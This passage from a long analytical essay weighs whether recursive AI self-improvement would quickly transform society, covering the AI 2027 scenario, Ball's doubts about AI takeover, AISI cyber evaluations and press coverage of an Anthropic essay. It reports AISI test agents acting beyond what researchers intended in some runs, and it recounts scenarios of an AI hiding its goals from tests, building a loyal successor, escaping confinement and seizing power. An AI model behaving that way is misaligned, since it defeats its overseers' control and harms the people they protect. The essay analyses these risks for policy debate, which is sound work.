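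After that, the speed depends on how long the robots take to double their numbers. Going from 100,000 robots to a billion takes a little over 13 doublings. That is about 13 years at one doubling a year, or a little over three years at one every three months. Existing factories could provide a head start, but converting or building a factory is slow compared with developing software. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber factory in 1941 and didn't reach its peak rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944.

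People could also lose control of an AI that builds its own successors. If the AI had goals its developers didn't intend, and could hide them from tests, it might pass them on. Ord warns in the Forethought paper that a single such AI could deliberately corrupt every AI that came after it. This would require only one new generation, without any factories or customers, so it might take a few months. The main obstacle would be the people who check the training data, the code and the finished model. Nobody outside the company would notice at first. To affect the rest of the world, the AI would still have to persuade people to give it power, or gain control of computers, weapons or factories.

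### The story in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, combines all of these routes. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and has two endings. The table shows the main steps towards the one in which OpenBrain keeps racing against China.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Type of step | Who has to use the AI? |
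|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast | AI progress | OpenBrain |
| Late 2026 | A cheaper model takes some jobs, especially from junior programmers | Effect on the world | Many firms |
| February 2027 | China steals OpenBrain's best model | Effect on the world | Nobody outside OpenBrain |
| March 2027 | AI becomes better at coding than the best people, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies | AI progress | OpenBrain |
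| September 2027 | An AI better than any human researcher makes algorithms improve about 50 times as fast | AI progress | OpenBrain |
| October 2027 | A leaked memo says this AI may have hidden goals, and the government steps up its oversight | Effect on the world | Nobody outside OpenBrain |
| Late 2027 | The AI builds a successor that is loyal to it | AI progress, and a loss of control | OpenBrain |
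| 2028 | The successor advises the government and directs robot factories in special economic zones | Effect on the world | Government, armed forces and manufacturers |
| 2030 | The AI kills nearly everyone | Effect on the world | Nobody else |

In the scenario, nearly all of the AI progress happens inside one company. But the AI can't act on a large scale until 2028, when the government, the armed forces and manufacturers start to depend on it. They move quickly because they fear China will get ahead. So the scenario does rely on adoption by a few powerful institutions. Surveys of how quickly ordinary firms adopt AI are a poor guide to how fast a frightened government would do so.

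In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down, goes back to a model whose reasoning people can read, and keeps control. Society is still transformed, and a small committee of officials and company leaders has enormous power over it.

The forecasts behind AI 2027 have changed several times. The scenario used 2027 as roughly the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median estimate had already moved to 2028 by the time it came out. Measurable progress in 2025 was about two thirds as fast as the scenario predicted, according to its authors' own grading. At the end of 2025, they published a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than their earlier model had. In spring 2026, they moved their estimates roughly a year and a half earlier.

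One part of the scenario now looks close to its original schedule. In it, AI doubles the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026 and triples it in January 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast by October 2026, although it measured capability rather than algorithmic progress, and AI wasn't the only cause. This estimate supports the rows about AI progress up to the end of 2026, but it isn't evidence for the later rows or for the claim that a government would let an AI run its factories within months.

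### Why speed would help whoever is ahead

Ord argues that self-improvement would widen the gap in capability between the leading AI and a rival a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes everything. If two companies are six months apart and both start to improve their models ten times as fast, the follower is still six months behind, but six months now brings as much progress as five years did before.

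There are already signs that a lead can look different when measured in time than when measured in capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. It found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models seemed to be catching up.

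However, the leaders were also improving faster. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. At the earlier rate, a model eight months behind could manage tasks half as long as the leaders could, while at the later rate, a model five and a half months behind could manage tasks a little less than half as long. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover overlapping periods, but it suggests that the followers got closer in time without getting closer in capability.

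Ord also expects society to have less time to learn. Self-improvement would probably speed up AI capabilities more than it sped up safety research, discussion within the company or the public's understanding. The jump from one released model to the next could also become larger. People often learn about a technology's dangers from the harm that weaker versions do. If a company went straight from a useful assistant to a system that could cause a disaster, people would have no intermediate system to learn from.

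Krier is more hopeful about safety research. He argues that automated research should also improve the monitoring and control of AI, because companies and their customers want agents that do what they are told. But to resolve Ord's concern, safety research would have to speed up at least as much as the rest of AI research. It might speed up less if it depends more on judgement that a program can't score. For instance, Anthropic's agents did very well on a scored safety problem, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

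### Does intelligence bring power?

In his 2026 essay *2023*, Ball strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within ten years. But he doubts that such a machine could take over the world, even if it wanted to and nobody had built safeguards against it.

Ball's reason is that intelligence is different from knowledge. He imagines a dry planet that is about to get rain. A superintelligent AI with a map of the planet couldn't work out exactly where every river would be in 50 years any faster than the rivers formed. Ball thinks that economies, animals and cells are often like this, so learning about them requires experiments, which take time and money. Other knowledge is secret, or nobody has written it down. No single employee at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, has all of the company's knowledge about making chips.

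To take over the world, an AI would therefore need to obtain capital and hidden knowledge, deal with unpredictable systems, and get past many procedures that people oversee. Ball's confidence comes from the combination of these obstacles. He says he would support a ban on AI development if he believed that an AI could go almost instantly from today's knowledge of molecular engineering to complete mastery.

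*What if superintelligence is just weak*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that an AI would only have to be better than people, not all-powerful. One commenter adds that Ball's argument would also prove that humans can't cause human extinction. Another, more sympathetic to Ball, thinks the real question is whether the things that could cause an existential catastrophe are "implausibly difficult", meaning that being very clever and working very hard isn't enough to do them.

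The reply describes a hypothetical future with a billion robots, in which AI runs the armed forces and the biology laboratories and does nearly every job. Almost everyone would have adopted AI by then, so although it is easy to see how an AI could take over in that world, the example doesn't show that a takeover could happen before wide adoption. Ball's obstacles matter much more in the early period, when an AI would still have to get hold of the robots and the laboratories.

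Barriers to adoption matter least for cyber operations, which need little capital and no new factories. Ball agrees that malicious use of AI will do harm, some of which might be catastrophic, but he objects to the idea of an AI that takes over the world.

Krier argues that human laws and infrastructure would hold back even an economy of AI agents. This argument has a different weakness, because it assumes that the agents broadly follow instructions. They wouldn't have to follow them perfectly, since companies already use incentives, monitoring and backups to manage employees whose aims differ from their own.

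In July 2026, AISI found that this assumption had failed in some of its own tests. It had given agents a cyber security challenge on a simulated network, and Mobile Europe reports that in 10 of 122 runs they took actions beyond what the researchers had intended, some of them directed at real people and organisations. AISI's security team, through the sort of monitoring Krier has in mind, noticed only after the agents had acted. Because these were tests of hacking ability, the rate is little guide to how often agents disobey in ordinary work, but the incident shows that instructions can't always be relied on to keep an agent within the law.

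### What attackers and defenders did in 2026

Cyber security is the only one of these routes with much evidence so far. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built a much harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI didn't expect any public model to complete it in 2026.

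AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

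The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was there to respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no real users. But according to Help Net Security, AISI thinks a larger budget, better scaffolding or a human guide could improve the results.

Zero Energy simulated a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the models' task was to gain control of its research systems. An AI that could do this to a real company could read many of its secrets, which weakens one of Ball's obstacles. It still wouldn't have access to what the staff know but have never written down.

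Real attacks in 2026 were much less sophisticated. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. But the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The AI tools worked faster and more cheaply than people and searched more thoroughly, but they gave the typical attacker no new capability. They were also easy to detect, though future tools might not be.

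The harm was still considerable. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard about more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One attack, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham called "AI-enabled", hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. CBS News reported that some of the department's services were still offline a week later.

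So a small number of people can already use AI to disrupt services that a whole country relies on, even if most firms haven't adopted it. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to widely available hacking tools, used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. AI had spread quickly among attackers, so this wasn't a case of one company with a secret lead, and the NCSC's account doesn't depend on self-improvement.

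Defenders have the same models and can use them to search their own systems for flaws before an attacker finds them. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) says Mythos Preview reportedly helped find 271 vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox. A British government project found hundreds of potential problems in government code during its pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

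A browser's developers can send a fix to millions of users, but many organisations have old systems that are hard to fix. According to techUK, the NCSC has warned that organisations with weak security are falling further behind those that defend themselves with AI. Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough.

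Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the newest models could probably break into some British organisations by themselves, though he doesn't regard the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he advises organisations to fix weaknesses in internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that nobody can repair or monitor. Diario TI reports that he expects open-weight models to reach this level of ability during 2027. If he is right, organisations have about a year, at most, before anyone can download a model like the ones that solved Zero Energy.

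## Why the two ideas are merged, and what follows from merging them

AI progress and social change can each happen without the other, yet people often talk about self-improving AI as if it were both. This is partly because the first writers on the subject described the machine and the fate of humanity together, sometimes in the same sentence.

### Good, Vinge and the schools of singularity

Good began the abstract of his paper with a claim about humanity: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In his most famous sentence, he went from a machine that designs better machines to an explosion in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Read literally, that sentence is only about intelligence, and being surpassed in intelligence does not necessarily change how people live. People still meet in clubs to play chess, decades after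 programs far surpassed the best human players.

Good then makes a claim about society, calling the machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that people can keep it under control. This would be true only if people left all later inventing to machines. The claim also does not cover how long it would take to build and use what the machines invented.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, joined the two ideas more closely in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." He called this event "the Singularity" and described it as a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", so the word referred to both a technical achievement and its effect on everyone.

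Vinge argued that recursive self-improvement would lead to the transformation of society. He thought confinement would fail, because an AI that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have what felt like years to talk its way out. A ban would fail too, because automation brings such an advantage that somebody else would build the technology. He also knew that people can be slow to take up new technology. If superhuman intelligence never arrived, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He thought slow adoption would limit ordinary progress but would stop mattering once something smarter than people was in charge.

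His argument is weakest on speed. He offered only an analogy for what might happen a month or two, or even a day or two, after the Singularity: the rise of humankind, which took many thousands of years.

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky protested against "Singularity paste" because people were using "singularity" in so many ways. He separated three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

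| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion (Good and Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, until AI far surpasses people |

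Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported one another but the strong claims tended to conflict. For example, forecasting the year 2099 by extending the historical trend in computer chips conflicts with Vinge's strong claim, under which no such forecast is possible, and with Yudkowsky's, under which progress will have departed from the trend long before then. Nobody can consistently hold all three strong claims, even though "believing in the Singularity" sounds like a single belief.

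The claims about an intelligence explosion cover minds and technology, but not jobs, output or governments. In 2007, the person who popularised "recursive self-improvement" was already objecting to people who mixed it with other ideas about the future.

### Measuring AI by world output

The word "takeoff" has also changed meaning. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they took, from minutes or days for a fast one to decades or centuries for a slow one. But Kokotajlo observed that people were usually vague about what had to happen before a takeoff counted as complete. Christiano's test solved this by using the time in which world output doubles. He meant output as a proxy, but many others treated the test as a definition, and so used economic statistics to answer a question about AI. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* later separated AI capabilities from economic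 output again, using "capabilities takeoff speed" as a measure of the AI alone.

Economists have added to the confusion by using much the same equation for AI and for technology in general. In Jones's equation for the whole economy, doubling the variable A means that each worker can eventually produce about twice as much, but in the AI version it means only that training takes half the compute.

Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If A had risen that much in the economy-wide version, the average worker would be on course to produce 700 times as much as in 2019. By comparison, world output growing at 3 per cent a year rises by about 23 per cent in seven years.

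Cunningham and colleagues avoid this mistake by giving economic output its own equation. Aghion, Jones and Jones worded their claim less carefully in 2019, in a sentence included in Cunningham's collection of definitions. They wrote that self-improving AI could lead to "unbounded machine intelligence and/or unbounded economic growth", but people disagree about whether it would lead to both or only one. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek were clearer in 2023, when they wrote that automating production would dramatically raise economic growth by itself, whereas automating research would speed up the transformation but "may not produce it in isolation".

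### One name for weak and strong claims

"Recursive self-improvement" has at least four thresholds, so evidence that AI has passed the lowest can sound like evidence that it is close to the highest. For example, the presenter of 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) says that AI "is now helping build the next generation of AI", and in the next sentence cites an Anthropic co-founder who thinks AI could be improving itself with no humans involved as soon as 2027. Each sentence is fair by itself, but together they make it easy to take the first as proof that the second has begun to come true, although AI can help for decades without being able to do the work alone.

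Once the name is popular, people also have a reason to apply it to whatever they are doing. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes how the phrase spread on social media after Anthropic's June essay. OpenAI's remark about "early signs" soon followed, and the Japanese company Sakana AI opened an "RSI Lab".

### Who gains from the dramatic reading

AI companies need investors, who are more likely to fund a technology that will transform the world than one that helps programmers. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Anthropic published its essay the week after it filed confidential papers for a stock market listing. Some observers wondered whether the company, then valued at $965 billion, was trying to create hype. Anthropic's listing in November raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of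 its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Smaller companies benefit too. The technology analyst Michael Spencer noticed that the latest very large seed funding rounds, which pay for a company's early work, were going to startups focused on self-improvement. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl describes the big AI companies as jumping on a "hype train".

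Others suspect a political motive. In October 2025, David Sacks, who led AI policy at the White House, accused Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was using fear to win rules that would hurt its competitors. The journalist Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* with a personal judgement that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw some marketing in the June essay, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

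The essay itself contains better evidence of sincerity. It says that recursive self-improvement alone wouldn't bring immediate social change, which a company that wanted only to excite investors would have had no reason to add.

Campaigners also have a reason to choose the frightening version, because frightened people are more likely to act. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes fear as the AI safety movement's main tool so far. When its reporter suggested that a more optimistic message might work better, Kokotajlo said his group's goal was careful analysis, not persuasion.

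The frightening version makes a better opening for journalists. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) starts with three alarming quotations, including Christiano's view that there is a "reasonable chance" that a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government within six months. The article then explains that Christiano's view is an outlier, and that even most people who worry about such disasters think they are more likely to be years away.

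People who play down the danger also have interests. Sacks worked for a government that wanted AI to grow quickly. DeepLearning.AI, which dismisses "science-fiction scenarios" as a way to scare people or get their money, sells AI courses and opposes a pause. Motives help explain why a claim spreads, but they are a poor guide to whether it's true.

### Confusion or a considered belief?

In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krier complains that people don't clearly distinguish better models from a changed society, but he doesn't name anyone who makes this mistake. Some of the people he may have in mind don't seem to be confused.

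One way to check whether a claim merges the two ideas is to look for a step between AI's progress and its effect on the world. Mother Jones quotes Cotra, who expects that if AI goes through the feedback loop, the resulting systems will be able to "very quickly develop novel weapons" and to overpower humanity in a conflict. Cotra describes what AI could do after it has improved itself, including a way it could affect people who never adopted it. The claim may be wrong, and the short quotation includes no argument for it, but someone who disagrees can dispute it, for instance by asking who would manufacture the weapons.

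The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also separates the steps, since he gives them different dates. According to Salvaggio, Patel predicted in November 2026 that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months, and that this would lead to AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier.

Another check is to ask for a separate probability for each idea. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027 at a little under half. He calls it a realistic possibility, "although unlikely", that humanity will lose control of its future that year or that daily life will be seriously disrupted.

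Kokotajlo told readers in November that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry". That remark alone doesn't explain why faster AI research would make someone sad, but he had already published *AI 2027*, which describes the steps in detail.

The views of these few prominent writers, who have had years to work them out, tell us little about what the public thinks. The confusion probably grows as claims pass from one person to the next. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about people who read a blog post about a newspaper article about the Singularity and came away with none of the three theses, only a vague idea that some nerds expected something huge to happen.

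### What Anthropic wrote, and how reporters told it

The June essay is an example of this. Near the start, Favaro and Clark write for Anthropic that current trends in AI "have huge implications" and that full recursive self-improvement could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Much later, they add the caveat that recursive improvement alone "does not suggest an immediate change" in industry or society. They explain that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or make an election happen earlier than the constitution allows.

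The two statements are consistent, because the first is about how large the effects could be and the second is about how soon they would come. Favaro and Clark think recursive self-improvement could lead to the transformation of society. They imagine the self-improving model dominating the economy once it is far more capable than people and has spread widely, but they admit they can't predict how long that spread would take.

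But Favaro and Clark make this caveat easy to miss by putting it near the end of a long essay. The introduction reports the eightfold rise in code without warning that it overstates productivity, which they admit only further down. They also move quickly from programming to entire organisations. In the future they think most likely, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Their productivity measurements come from a single AI company and don't show that a hospital or a construction firm could do the same.

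Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* and Nolan's article for Fortune both covered the essay as news. The table shows how they handled five of the essay's more cautious points.

| In the essay | Nolan | Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Full self-improvement isn't inevitable | Omitted | Omitted |
| People will probably still set the direction of research while AI development speeds up | Omitted | Omitted; full self-improvement is "the likely next step" |
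| The eightfold rise in code overstates the gain in productivity | Includes the figure without the warning | Omits both |
| The world should have the option of a pause, and Anthropic would expect to join one if its rivals verifiably did | Headline: Anthropic "urges a global pause"; the article explains that rivals would have to agree | Omitted |
| Self-improvement alone wouldn't immediately change society | Omitted | Omitted |

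Both reports make full automation sound closer than the essay does, but neither claims that it would rapidly transform society. Axios quotes Clark as saying the "big story" is that AI progress will speed up, and ends by noting that AI companies aren't sure what the impact on the world will be. This fairly separates the two questions, but a reader who already assumed that self-improving AI means social upheaval would find nothing in either report to correct that assumption.

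Scientific American goes slightly further, attributing to Anthropic the view that the speed of AI development could have "huge implications" for society. The magazine added the words "for society". The addition is reasonable, since Favaro and Clark go on to mention science and healthcare, but without the later caveat it makes the claim sound more immediate.

In the same article, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa accuses the company of "flirting with the idea of the singularity", a word that Favaro and Clark never use. So critics can also merge the two ideas, by reading a claim about AI research as a claim about the end of the world as we know it. Giansiracusa is more convincing about the code, which he takes as a sign that AI is helpful, but not that it has made a great leap.

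### Two opposite errors

People who merge the two ideas can make two opposite mistakes. The first is to infer social upheaval from statistics about code. Favaro and Clark mention in a footnote that GitHub, where most of the world's programmers keep their code, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026, it was recording 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year.

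Favaro and Clark use this only to show that the website is under strain. An agent can save its changes every few minutes, and the count includes code that nobody will ever run. Someone could still easily take it as a sign that the software industry has become fourteen times as productive, and that other industries will follow. To conclude from commits that society is changing, you would need to show that the code becomes finished products, that people use them, and that something similar is happening outside software.

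Business Standard's *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed* gives some reason for doubt. It cites a global PwC survey of workers in which 14 per cent used generative AI every day and only 6 per cent used agents. The survey predates the best models of late 2026, but those figures are far below the level of AI use at Anthropic.

The second mistake is to infer from normal economic growth that AI can't be accelerating. Kokotajlo gives several examples in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. Some people had told him that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise it would already be adding to world growth. Others said that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50 per cent chance by 2032 should give almost the same chance to world growth of 8 per cent a year by 2025.

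Kokotajlo replies that growth is an effect of what AI can do and may come late. He compares using growth figures to forecast AI to using the planet's temperature to forecast how much coal and oil people will burn. In one of his scenarios, a government takes over the country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI. It costs $10,000 per hour of thinking, so almost no business can afford it. But it is very good at predicting what people will do, and one copy might be enough to win a political struggle.

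Kokotajlo also gives a historical example. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still on much the same path as in antiquity, and growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. The peoples who lost their land would have had almost no warning from world growth figures. He cautions against relying heavily on such analogies, and this conquest took two centuries, not a few months.

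Normal growth is still weak evidence against an acceleration in AI research. Suppose the chance of a normal year for the world economy is 99 per cent if AI research isn't accelerating and 95 per cent if it is. Someone who gave acceleration a 50 per cent chance should lower that to about 49 per cent after a normal year. Ten normal years in a row would count for much more, because by then an acceleration would have had time to affect the economy. Normal growth is better evidence about adoption, which has to happen before most of AI's economic effects can appear.

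### Slowing AI, or preparing society for it

Amodei wrote in an essay published on 30 November 2026 that the risks of AI depend on the people who build it and on the societies that govern it (discussed in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A policy directed at one of these groups may do little to change the other.

Amodei announced in the essay that Anthropic was delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI behave in line with human values and intentions). WPXI reports that he considers this a substantial delay, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

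The 14-day rule directly slows the feedback loop. If a new generation takes three months, the rule would add at most about 15 per cent to that. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

A sceptical blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original date or the new one. In its stock market filing of 26 October, Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to its business. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because it was joining a set of global indexes, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

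The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is probably this small because other companies carry on and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue. A training run that starts late can also use what the researchers learned in the meantime.

80,000 Hours points out that even a complete halt to training would leave today's models in use. A halt therefore wouldn't save the jobs that existing AI can do, or stop the criminals who attacked British organisations in the autumn of 2026, many of whom used cheap open models.

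A delay can give people time before the next, more capable model. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help develop the means to slow automated AI research if necessary. In their letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but they didn't ask for a slowdown now.

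In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan break the letter's argument into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good response. Each claim needs its own evidence. They also suggest that, with preparation, governments might be able to manage the risks of automated research while AI spreads more widely than it does today. This suggestion makes sense only if AI progress and its spread through society are different things.

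Kapoor and colleagues would concentrate on how society responds. In November 2026, they founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, because they think people and organisations will determine the pace of change more than AI's capabilities will. They reject what they call "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They want serious reform of the institutions that organise knowledge, work and government, and they call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI's risks. A hospital, for example, might keep paper procedures and train staff to use them so that it can still treat patients when its computers fail.

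Redesigning clinical trials would be one such reform. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, raises the objection that organisations in a hurry often break controls they later wish they had kept. He answers that waiting isn't neutral either, because the tools arrive anyway and people then use them according to old habits.

Resilience is useful whether AI progress speeds up or stalls. It would help against an attack that used today's models, and it doesn't depend on a company keeping a promise that outsiders can't check. But it takes time to build. If Cotra is right about what could come out of the feedback loop, a well-prepared hospital would offer little protection, and slowing the loop would matter far more.

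The two approaches can also support each other. An organisation could use a six-week delay to repair software that the next model might be able to attack. Nobody could redesign the clinical trial system in that time, so that work would have to start long before anyone knew whether AI progress would accelerate. A government that waited for unusual economic growth before starting might be years too late.
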